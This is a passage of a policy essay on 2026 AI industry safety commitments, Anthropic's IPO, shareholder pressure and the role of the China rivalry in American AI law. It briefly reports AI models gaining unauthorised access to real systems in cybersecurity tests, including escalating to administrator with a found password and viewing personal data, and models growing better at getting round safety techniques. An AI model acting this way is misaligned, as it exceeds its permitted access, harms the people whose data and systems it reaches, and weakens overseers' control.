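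Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, wrote that the two companies now seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and still seemed to lack serious preventative controls.

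Both companies also accepted continuing demands on their resources. OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20% extra compute, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). That looks like a much bigger burden than the roughly 1% that Astral Codex Ten estimated for rules like California's and New York's, though the percentages may not be of the same total. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April.

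OpenAI also applied its strictest category for the first time when it rated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*, published on September 1. It chose that rating because, with the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The rating required stronger safeguards before release. A company trying to avoid its own framework's requirements could have found reasons to rate the model lower.

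Anthropic announced its next delay on November 30, without a preceding incident. Amodei said the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from frontier development to safety projects.

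Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that such a delay loses only two or three days of progress, which suggests that the sacrifice was smaller than it sounds. Moving 100 skilled people may well have set Anthropic back more.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Anthropic's announced six-week pause in pretraining is a real delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) shared the announcement on the forum LessWrong, where one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would use the time and compute for later stages of training. Another replied that someone would probably blow the whistle if the pause were fake.

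The delay also came while AI development was accelerating rapidly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with AI's help. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Amodei comparing this to a driver who used to travel at 60 miles an hour, could now do 200, and chooses 90. By that comparison, Anthropic is moving at less than half the speed it could, but 50% faster than before.

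Amodei claims more broadly in the November essay that Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. This is hard to check because nobody can observe what Anthropic would have earned otherwise. The 2026 pauses are better evidence because they have dates and lengths, but companies chose them case by case and can end them the same way.

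### Do good practices spread?

Amodei says the race to the top depends on companies imitating one another, which he believes works best when the leading company sets the example. He distinguishes this from a race to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. He admits that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

Safety frameworks are probably the best example of companies adopting a safety measure after a rival did. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed three months later. OpenAI credited other organisations' "Responsible Scaling Policies" in its framework and encouraged the rest of the industry to adopt similar approaches. Embedded evaluators may be another example. Anthropic committed to them first, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four outside groups in November 2026.

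The second example is less clear because the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had also called for similar steps in September, so OpenAI may have been responding to the government. The two companies may also have similar monitoring tools because both had just seen their own models break into real systems. Amodei's stories about recruits make the mechanism plausible, but his company benefits most from the claim. Testing it properly would require knowing why the other companies changed.

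Imitation could also weaken standards. Anthropic's footnote appeared in October 2024, OpenAI's competitor clause followed six months later, and Anthropic's rewrite came ten months after that. This order doesn't show that either company copied the other, but once one well-known developer has made its promises conditional, a second probably risks less damage to its reputation by doing the same.

### Is competition the real cause?

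A company might prefer to blame its rivals when it loosens a safety commitment that it wanted to loosen anyway. The commitment could have been badly designed or about to become expensive, since even a company with no competitors loses revenue when it delays a product.

Bad design explains some of what happened. The changelog in Anthropic's policy records several earlier changes that made it less strict, with reasons that have nothing to do with rivals:

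- In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened one of the intervals that trigger a full round of tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval pushed teams towards frequent tests rather than thorough ones.
- In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level in advance, because dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels.
- In May 2025 it stopped requiring one set of security measures to stop sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that theft was not the main danger at that level.

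OpenAI likewise stopped tracking persuasion under its framework in 2025, saying the risk needed broader solutions and didn't fit its definition of severe harm. Competitive pressure could have influenced any of these decisions without being mentioned, but each stated reason is at least believable.

The 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy is the best evidence so far that rivalry, or the expectation of it, weakened a commitment. Anthropic replaced fixed lists of safeguards, which it had found "overly rigid", with a requirement to argue that a model is safe. It also made its promises to delay depend on rivals as a general rule, where the old policy had done so only in a footnote. Flaws in the old policy's design explain the first change but not the second. Anthropic could have promised to pause until it had a strong safety argument, whatever its rivals did, and it makes nearly that promise for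 the case where it is clearly ahead.

It is weaker evidence about conduct, since a company can win the freedom to race and then not use it. Anthropic's own table suggests one test. If the company gains a clear lead with a highly capable model and still does not slow down, rivals were not the real obstacle to slowing down. A federal law would provide another test, because a developer that wants to be careful but fears being overtaken should support a rule that also binds its competitors.

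The pauses of 2026 show that a frightening incident can outweigh competition for a few weeks, but they do not settle whether rivals have led companies to loosen their safety commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down at around the same time in the summer, so each risked less than it would have by stopping alone. One of the LessWrong commenters made the same point about the winter delay, noting that safety problems had also slowed OpenAI that autumn.

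Neither company's clauses distinguish between American and Chinese rivals. A Chinese open-weight model that could help make biological weapons might well trigger OpenAI's. But Amodei says that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. These figures suggest that the closest rival is usually another American company. If so, most of the pressure behind these clauses probably comes from companies that Congress could regulate. Anthropic's policy favours that kind of solution, in which outside bodies would judge the safety arguments of every relevant developer and countries would align their standards to avoid a race to the bottom.

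## Does going public make an AI company resist tougher rules?

Congress could ease the rivalry between American AI companies by binding all of them to the same rule. A company with public shareholders might still oppose that rule, because a delay can cost it revenue even when no competitor gets ahead. So far, no public evidence shows a frontier developer opposing a particular safety rule because of an IPO. Anthropic called for stricter rules in June, September and November 2026, while it was preparing and completing its IPO. But the incentive to resist is strong, and research on other industries suggests that stock-market pressure makes companies somewhat less safe.

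### Why shareholders might want lighter rules

A company's market value largely reflects what investors expect it to earn. Anthropic was worth $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, Huamani reported, or about 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Investors who pay that much expect sales to grow enormously, mostly from new models.

A rule that delays a new model also delays its sales, but the developer must still pay on schedule for chips and data centres it ordered years ahead. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, some of Anthropic's contracts require minimum payments however little its customers buy. Missing certain payments could trigger defaults on other debts and put its access to compute at risk.

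The people who decide whether an AI company supports a rule also own shares in it. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported that each of the seven co-founders holds a stake worth more than $20 billion, and that Anthropic's 5,300 employees together hold an estimated $232 billion, an average of roughly $44 million each. Ordinary staff could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first trading day but had to keep the rest, so they would lose a lot of money if the price later fell.

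Quarterly reporting adds to the pressure on a listed company, because its share price can fall within minutes if the results disappoint. The benefits of safety work come slowly, and most go to people who own no shares in the company. Investors can see how much the company spends on testing, but not whether the tests prevented a biological attack.

Shareholders also can't lose more than the value of their shares, so they have little financial reason to care about damage beyond that. If an accident did $10 trillion of damage, for example, Anthropic's shareholders wouldn't have to cover the rest. Large index funds are a partial exception, since they own part of almost every big listed company and would lose money if a catastrophe damaged the whole economy.

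Private AI companies feel much of this pressure too. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that he was back four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the board members who had removed him left. OpenAI had no public shareholders at the time. An IPO adds a daily share price and quarterly forecasts to financial pressure that already exists.

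### From the June filings to the November IPO

On June 1, Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus, the document that describes a company to possible investors. OpenAI filed its own shortly afterwards. Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that, in the same fortnight, both companies warned that AI was advancing too fast for regulation to keep up, released their most powerful models so far, and offered free tools to attract developers.

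Companies prepare filings, models and research papers months in advance, so the timing, though it looks hypocritical, is weak evidence that the warnings were insincere. It does show that neither company thought the dangers were a reason to avoid public investors.

SpaceX also went public in June. It had absorbed xAI, the maker of the Grok models, in February, so xAI reached the stock market before Anthropic did. SpaceX also has a rocket and satellite business, so a delayed AI model would probably affect its share price less than Anthropic's.

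In an interview published on September 12, Altman said that an OpenAI IPO now would be "ill-advised" and put it off until at least 2027, according to Randall (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*. Amodei's first essay on pacing came out the same day, and Altman agreed that the industry should slow down. Altman may have delayed the IPO out of caution, but OpenAI also had weak results to show investors. It took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

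Anthropic went ahead with its IPO in November, pricing 980 million shares at $83 each. The total of about $81 billion made it the largest IPO on record. When the offering closed, Anthropic announced that the banks running the sale had used their option to buy another 147 million shares. A private sale of shares raised a further $26 billion. The share price rose 17% on the first day of trading.

Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reported that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, a net loss of $23.3 billion and future spending commitments of about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Those commitments equal roughly 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

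Most of the net loss was an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares, and Anthropic is not short of cash. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) calculated that the company had $131 billion on hand before the IPO and positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. So Anthropic could survive a few months' delay. The commitments would be a bigger problem if growth stopped for years.

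### What a 60-to-90-day delay might cost

Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of what it would lose if a rule delayed its new models. Mowshowitz gives third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, which was 45% more than in the second quarter, or an increase of about $5.2 billion. The estimate assumes that:

- revenue would otherwise keep growing by $5.2 billion a quarter;
- all of this growth depends on new models;
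- the rule pushes the growth back by 60 or 90 days, while existing models go on selling;
- rivals face the same rule, so no customers leave.

A 90-day delay then costs a quarter's worth of growth, $5.2 billion, in every quarter that follows. A 60-day delay costs two-thirds of that.

| | 60-day delay | 90-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue lost per quarter | $3.5 billion | $5.2 billion |
| Revenue lost over a year | $14 billion | $21 billion |
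| Lost profit as a share of market value, if costs fall too | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Lost profit as a share of market value, if costs stay fixed | 0.8% | 1.2% |

The third row uses Anthropic's adjusted operating margin of 11%, a measure of profit that leaves out some costs. The last row is probably more accurate in the short run, because payments on the chip contracts don't fall when sales do. If revenue grew by 45% every quarter instead, a 90-day delay would cost about $57 billion over a year, or 3.3% of market value if costs stay fixed.

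Although these sums are large, they are small relative to the value of a company whose shares can rise 17% in a day. A one-off delay that applies to everyone should therefore not frighten shareholders much, though they might sell if they took it as a sign of stricter rules to come.

The assumption about rivals matters most. Mills notes that Anthropic's customers can cut their usage fairly quickly, so if a competitor released a better model during the wait, Anthropic could lose existing sales as well as growth. A listed company has a reason to prefer rules that bind every competitor, or no rules at all. American rules would not bind Chinese developers, so worried shareholders give the company another reason to bring up China.

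Amodei's proposed waiting period would cost less than the table suggests, because the company could sell its new model in the meantime. The loss would come later, because slower research would delay future models.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that contains its prospectus, states in its opening pages that the company is a public benefit corporation. Such a company may not simply maximise profit, but must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

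This could deter some buyers. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the shares less because of it, and PitchBook (2026), which analyses private companies, listed Anthropic's governance among the factors that could change how investors priced the IPO. Anthropic still sold a record amount of stock.

On regulation, Anthropic mostly warned investors about political risks. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that the company said its positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The company listed possible investigations, worse treatment in government contracts and trouble with staff visas. It also said it had backed political groups and expected to continue.

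Anthropic's dispute with the government gave that warning a basis. In February, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the armed forces use it for all lawful purposes, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Shareholders who wanted Anthropic to be quieter about safety could point to this dispute, although it concerned limits on how the government used the company's models rather than rules for developers.

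Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would pace development only if the whole industry did. He thought the company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. He also said its core business plan was recursive self-improvement, and noted its claim that it would lose to rivals without it. If he is right, shareholders have invested in the process that Amodei most wants the government to slow down.

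Anthropic admitted that these aims could conflict. It told investors that its success depends on having the best models, and that the models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

The prospectus is still a poor guide to how Anthropic will behave. Lawyers write prospectuses to disclose every risk that shareholders might later sue over, and Anthropic's shares would be harder to sell if it sounded eager to give up revenue. Only 11 days after those shares began trading, Anthropic announced the six-week delay to its next model's pretraining, even though there was no industry-wide agreement.

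### Disclosure and lawsuits

Selling shares to the public also gives a company reasons to be careful. American law requires it to describe its main risks, and investors can sue if it leaves out something important. Mills counted 69,800 words in Anthropic's risk section, compared with 15,600 in the one from Meta's IPO filing.

Some of what a company discloses when it goes public is useful to people other than investors. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more login details and looked at someone's personal information. The company also said that its models were becoming better at getting round some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's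 S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

But disclosure rules require a company to describe a risk, not reduce it. A clear warning also protects the company, because an investor who was warned will struggle to claim later that the company hid the problem. The rules also serve investors rather than the public. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic wrote little about the risks to everyone else, and wants a second prospectus for the public.

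Lawsuits can make carelessness expensive. Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 to settle charges by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock-market regulator, that it had misled investors about the safety of its 737 MAX aircraft. Two of the aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people. The penalty came years after the crashes and was small for a company of Boeing's size.

Liability works even less well for the largest AI risks. Anthropic warned that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company also can't pay damages greater than its value, so the threat of a lawsuit stops growing once the harm is large enough to bankrupt it. Ordinary lawsuits probably do more to prevent medium-sized accidents, such as a model breaking into another company's computers. People can bring these lawsuits whether or not the company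 has gone public.

### Can shareholders overrule the founders?

Public shareholders have almost no formal power at Anthropic. The co-founders jointly hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, regardless of what happens to the rest of the stock. They could therefore outvote an investor who bought every share on the market. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the arrangement to ones that other founders have used to keep control.

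Anthropic's founders effectively choose three of its seven directors, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints the other four. The trustees aren't allowed to hold Anthropic stock directly, so unlike the founders they don't get richer when the price rises. In October the trust added Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. If so, it would be less useful in a technical dispute about whether a model is safe.

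This structure blocks one way an IPO could weaken safety. At most listed companies, shareholders who dislike a costly delay can replace the directors or support a takeover, but at Anthropic they can only sell their shares. Selling can still harm the company, because a low share price makes it harder to raise money for chips and to keep staff who expect valuable stock.

All seven founders, together with a majority of voting shareholders, can also dissolve the trust. NPR quoted Roberto Tallarita, a professor at Harvard Law School, who described a dispute over whether to delay a very advanced model by a couple of months for extra tests, in which the founders and employees could together neutralise the trustees. They also have the most money at stake. OpenAI's staff and investors showed in 2023 that a board can lose such a fight even when it has the legal right to act.

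The rule that all seven founders must agree makes this harder, since one dissenter is enough to save the trust. However, the LessWrong user loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, before the IPO, that Anthropic had kept the trust agreement private, so outsiders could not check its terms.

The founders' control can also end. The company that holds their special share loses its extra votes if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in it. The trust would then still choose most of the board, but public shareholders would have a much larger say over everything else.

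The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. The pledge is voluntary, and it only partly removes their incentive to protect the share price. A founder with a $20 billion stake would still keep $4 billion, and the charities would also receive more if the price were high.

Members of the public who own no shares can't enforce a public benefit corporation's duty to balance profit with the public good, because Delaware law lets only shareholders sue over it. There are also few precedents, since few public benefit corporations have sold shares to the public, and those were far smaller than Anthropic. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, argues that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery". The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expected the company to ask investors for patience during its first years on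 the stock market while it spent billions of dollars.

Amodei promised that patience would not come at the expense of safety. "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure," he said on the day of the listing. His voting power makes that promise easier to keep than it would be for most chief executives. It also means little would stop the founders if they changed their minds together.

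### The regulatory capture charge

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, thinks Anthropic wants regulation because the company would profit from it. In *AI leaders beg* (2026), Axios reported that he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape the rules to suit themselves. He made the same accusation in October 2025, when he said Anthropic's strategy relied on "fear-mongering". If he is right, an IPO should make an AI company more eager for rules, because investors would pay more for a business with fewer competitors.

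His argument works best for costs that are the same for every company. Suppose a law requires $20 million of paperwork and audits a year. That is about 0.03% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace, 3% for a company with revenue of $600 million, and 40% for one with $50 million, which might lead the smallest company to give up.

Amodei replied in 2025 that the laws Anthropic supports exempt small companies and that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers. California's SB 53 places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and Illinois uses the same figure for audits. The company with $50 million would therefore not have to pay for those duties or audits. A revenue threshold can also spare well-funded challengers. Investors have put billions of dollars into newer developers such as Mistral, Thinking Machines Lab and Safe Superintelligence,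 but these companies earn much less revenue than Anthropic or OpenAI.

That is a good answer for the laws that exist, which burden large companies more than small ones. It is weaker for some of the stricter proposals:

- If officials could block a release, a start-up with one model and little income would suffer more from a refusal than Anthropic, which has other products to sell.
- If developers had to control their models after release, nobody could lawfully publish a powerful open-weight model. Companies that sell closed models would lose some of their cheapest competitors.

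Amodei's waiting period fits the charge less well. It would apply when a model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, so it would mainly slow the leading companies and give others time to catch up. But it might also protect the leader by stopping a fast rival from overtaking it.

Anthropic's conflicts with the government, including its court fight with the Pentagon, are evidence that it has not captured its regulators. But a company can seek rules that help it and fail to get them, and it can sincerely believe in a rule that also makes it money. A better way to judge a proposal is to ask whether it would prevent serious harm and whether a narrower version would prevent the same harm with less damage to competition.

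### Injuries at listed companies

Researchers haven't had time to study AI companies before and after an IPO, but they have studied how stock-market pressure affects workplace injuries. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, combined American workplace injury records with analysts' profit forecasts. They compared companies that met or only just beat the forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. A company that only just reaches its forecast is more likely to have cut costs or pushed its workers harder to do so.

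Injury and illness rates were roughly 5 to 15% higher at the companies that only just met forecasts. In one comparison, about one worker in 24 was hurt or ill in a year, against one in 27 at other companies. The companies that only just met forecasts also had heavier workloads and unusually low discretionary spending, which fits the explanation. But something else, such as a sudden rise in orders, could have affected both profits and injuries, so the study doesn't prove that the forecasts caused the higher rates.

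The link was weaker where unions were stronger and where a company's insurance premiums rose more after injuries. This suggests managers cut safety less when someone is watching or when accidents soon cost the company money. Neither condition holds for catastrophic AI risks, which outsiders struggle to observe and insurers may be unable to cover.

Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2021), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, studied companies moving in the opposite direction, from public to private ownership. Private equity firms buy companies with investors' money and usually take any listed ones off the stock market. The researchers compared injury rates at individual workplaces before and after a buyout with those at similar workplaces whose owners had not changed.

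Injury rates fell by roughly 11 to 15% after buyouts of listed companies and stayed lower, but did not change after buyouts of companies that were already private. Both groups got new owners, but only the first left the stock market, so the drop may be due to leaving the market rather than to the change of owner. However, private equity firms choose which companies to buy, and they may have picked listed companies whose safety was easy to improve.

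Together, the studies suggest that public shareholders have a modest effect on safety. About 10% more accidents would matter a great deal if the accidents were catastrophes, but that increase is far smaller than the effects of racing in the mathematical models, where close competition can multiply the danger.

The comparison with AI is loose. Factories have many small accidents, so a manager soon finds out when cuts have gone too far. AI developers might get no such warning before a very large accident, which would make the same pressure more dangerous. But Anthropic's founders can ignore an unhappy shareholder more safely than most managers in these studies could. Both studies also measured conduct rather than lobbying, and how well a company maintains its own precautions doesn't show whether it will oppose a law.

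### How investors have reacted so far

AI-related shares fell around the world on September 14, the first trading day after Amodei's essay on pacing. Investors worried that an industry-wide slowdown would spread to other companies and hold back the use of AI. The fall is the best evidence that shareholders dislike the idea of slower development. It is weak evidence about regulation, because Amodei was one chief executive making a proposal and the fall followed a week of other alarming news.

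Some investors may not have expected a slowdown. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, thought investors would not necessarily see the calls for one as bad news unless the companies gave up their IPOs and stopped buying compute and training models. "That's not what they're saying," he told CNBC, as Randall reported. By August, Anthropic had agreed to spend $517 billion on compute in 11 months.

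The fall on November 5 was much larger. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reported that investors feared the Democrats' recent win in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction, and also worried about how companies were financing AI and whether the spending would pay off.

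Limits on data centres would restrict the supply of compute, which affects chip makers and builders directly, whereas most proposed safety rules for models would leave a company free to build as much as it liked. The November fall shows that political news can lower AI share prices, but nobody can tell how much of the fall came from politics, let alone from the prospect of safety regulation.

Anthropic's own shares, by contrast, stood about 45% above their $83 offer price by December 4, after falling below it within a week of the IPO, Fortune reported. The company had announced its pretraining delay on November 30. Other news could explain the rise, including reports that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing. Still, investors evidently did not punish the delay severely, which is consistent with the small losses in the table above.

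### Do listed companies oppose rules more?

AI companies' positions on regulation don't split neatly between listed and private firms. Musk backed Amodei's September call after SpaceX had gone public. Meta, listed since 2012, and Andreessen Horowitz, a private venture capital firm, have both funded campaigns against state AI laws. Rivalry, ideology and business model could each explain these positions at least as well as an IPO.

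The closest thing to resistance came in June, two weeks after Anthropic's confidential filing. Officials had flagged some of its models as dangerous because a flaw let users bypass their safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic called the problem minor and said rival models could do the same things without a bypass. Anthropic had a motive to say this because it was protecting its IPO, but dozens of security executives signed a letter that made a similar point, describing the ability as normal in any model built to write secure code. Anthropic was also disputing one decision about its own models rather than opposing a general rule.

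An IPO could influence a company less visibly, through the details of the rules it supports. Anthropic has favoured a waiting period that lets it keep selling its newest model, and limits on speed that would bind its rivals too. Both would protect its revenue, though there are also good safety reasons for binding everyone. However, Amodei has asked for government power to block releases and training runs, which could cost his shareholders far more than a 90-day wait. Congress has not yet voted on a bill that would show whether Anthropic still supports that power when it is close to becoming law.

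## How has competition with China shaped American AI law?

Opponents of AI rules have warned about China in nearly every American fight over AI law since 2024. The warning has swayed President Trump much more than legislatures. It was probably decisive once, in May 2026, when Trump refused to sign a draft order on AI security because he did not want to endanger the American lead. At other times, Congress and several states have acted despite the warning. In June 2026, officials treated the rivalry as a reason for restriction and used export law to take an American company's best models off the market.

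The last column of this table is a judgement about how different each decision would have been if nobody had mentioned China.

| Date | Decision | Effect of the China argument |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 | Small |
| January 2025 | Trump repeals Biden's AI order | Small |
| July 2025 | Senate rejects a ban on state AI laws | The argument failed |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | The argument failed |
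| December 2025 | Trump signs an order against state AI laws | Large |
| December 2025 | New York enacts the RAISE Act | The argument failed |
| May 2026 | Trump drops a draft order on AI security | Probably decisive |
| June 2026 | Commerce Department restricts Anthropic's models | Helped the restriction |
| September 2026 | Trump chooses a voluntary accord over new rules | Moderate |

### How companies sold the race

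Technology executives invoked competition with China before today's AI models existed. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that in 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. A year earlier, Sam Altman had told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

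The day after Trump took office in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, ran a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War" and linked to a five-point plan. Scale already had a $249 million deal with the Pentagon, so it stood to gain if the government took the AI race with China seriously.

OpenAI made the case at greater length in March 2025, when the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan. Its submission mentions China more than 30 times and brings it into every proposal. OpenAI used the rivalry to argue for faster data centre construction, more government use of AI, looser copyright limits on training data and federal law that would override state AI rules. Most of these proposals have little to do with safety, which suggests that China had become an argument for whatever a company wanted. Samm Sacks, a China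 specialist at the think tank New America, called it an "open secret" in Washington that adding the word China gets things done.

Companies also cite competition with China to support opposite policies. Anthropic says America should sell China fewer advanced chips, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by selling its technology to the world. Each position suits the company that holds it, though either company may be sincere. Transformer also has an interest in the debate, since its main funder pays for work on catastrophic AI risks and has close links with Anthropic.

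### California's vetoed bill

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, test each model for dangerous abilities, be able to shut it down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of at least $500 million in damage. No state has since enacted anything as strict as that release ban.

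Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website to urge Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. Elon Musk supported it, and Anthropic said that the benefits of the amended version probably outweighed the drawbacks.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, in a message that didn't mention China. He objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and size instead of how people used them, so it could miss dangerous small models and give the public a false sense of security. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

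The governor had that many companies to lose, which would have been enough reason to hesitate even if China had no AI industry. The lobbying campaign included warnings about China and may well have influenced him, but nothing he said in public suggests that those warnings were what persuaded him.

### Biden's order and the AI Action Plan

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety test results to the government. It gave officials no power to delay a release. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

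In its July 2024 platform, the Republican Party promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, claiming that it held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Trump repealed the order six months later, on the day DeepSeek released its R1 model, whose quality surprised many Americans. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 had proved Trump right, because Biden's order "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". But the promise came before R1, and ordinary party politics is enough to explain the repeal. The order also can't have hampered companies much, since sending the government test results takes far less time than running the tests.

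Biden's officials were at least as worried about China. Transformer notes that Axios reporters found every background conversation with senior Biden officials came back to China. The administration introduced sweeping export controls on chips in October 2022, then added safety reporting for American developers. So a government can fully believe in the race with China and still want safety rules.

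The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by describing a race for "global dominance" in AI. Under the plan, agencies were to remove regulatory barriers, speed up data centre construction, and consider a state's AI rules when awarding certain federal funds. The plan also called for government testing of frontier models, including Chinese ones, for national security risks.

The race with China was the plan's central idea, but the officials behind the plan probably favoured light regulation anyway. Sacks was an investor in AI companies, another adviser had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and a third had been a managing director at Scale AI.

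### The attempts to block state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The ban covered far more than frontier models, including rules on deepfakes and automated hiring, and the bill set no federal safety rules to replace the state laws. Supporters said that 50 sets of state rules would hold American companies back in competition with China.

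On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had briefly agreed to a five-year version but backed out, saying it could stop states from protecting children and musicians. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had also objected. The margin overstates opposition to the ban, because even Ted Cruz, its main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was sure to lose. Still, the China argument did not keep the Republican majority united, even though Republicans had few objections to it in principle, because child safety and states' rights mattered more.

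Republican leaders tried again that autumn to add the measure to the annual defence bill. Trump wrote that without a single federal standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race", but Congress left the measure out.

Trump then acted alone, signing an order on December 11, 2025 that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome of those laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding. The order describes American companies as racing foreign adversaries and needing freedom from "cumbersome regulation" to win. Trump had made the same argument about China for weeks, so it was probably a major reason for the order, though lobbying and a general dislike of Democratic states' rules also help explain it.

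An executive order cannot cancel a state law; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. The Justice Department has since joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). That law covers businesses that use AI, so even a complete victory would leave rules for frontier developers in place.

Members of Congress who want to preempt state AI laws now offer safety rules in exchange. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. In return, the largest developers would face outside audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation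 Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and labour unions and consumer groups also attacked it. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The Senate draft of September 2026 included the power to block unsafe models and a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. A company could challenge a blocked release in federal court. Cruz, the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar negotiated the draft but disagreed about who should run the safety tests, Stan reported. The talks stalled before anyone published a text.

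| Proposal | State laws overridden for | Federal safety rules in return |
|---|---|---|
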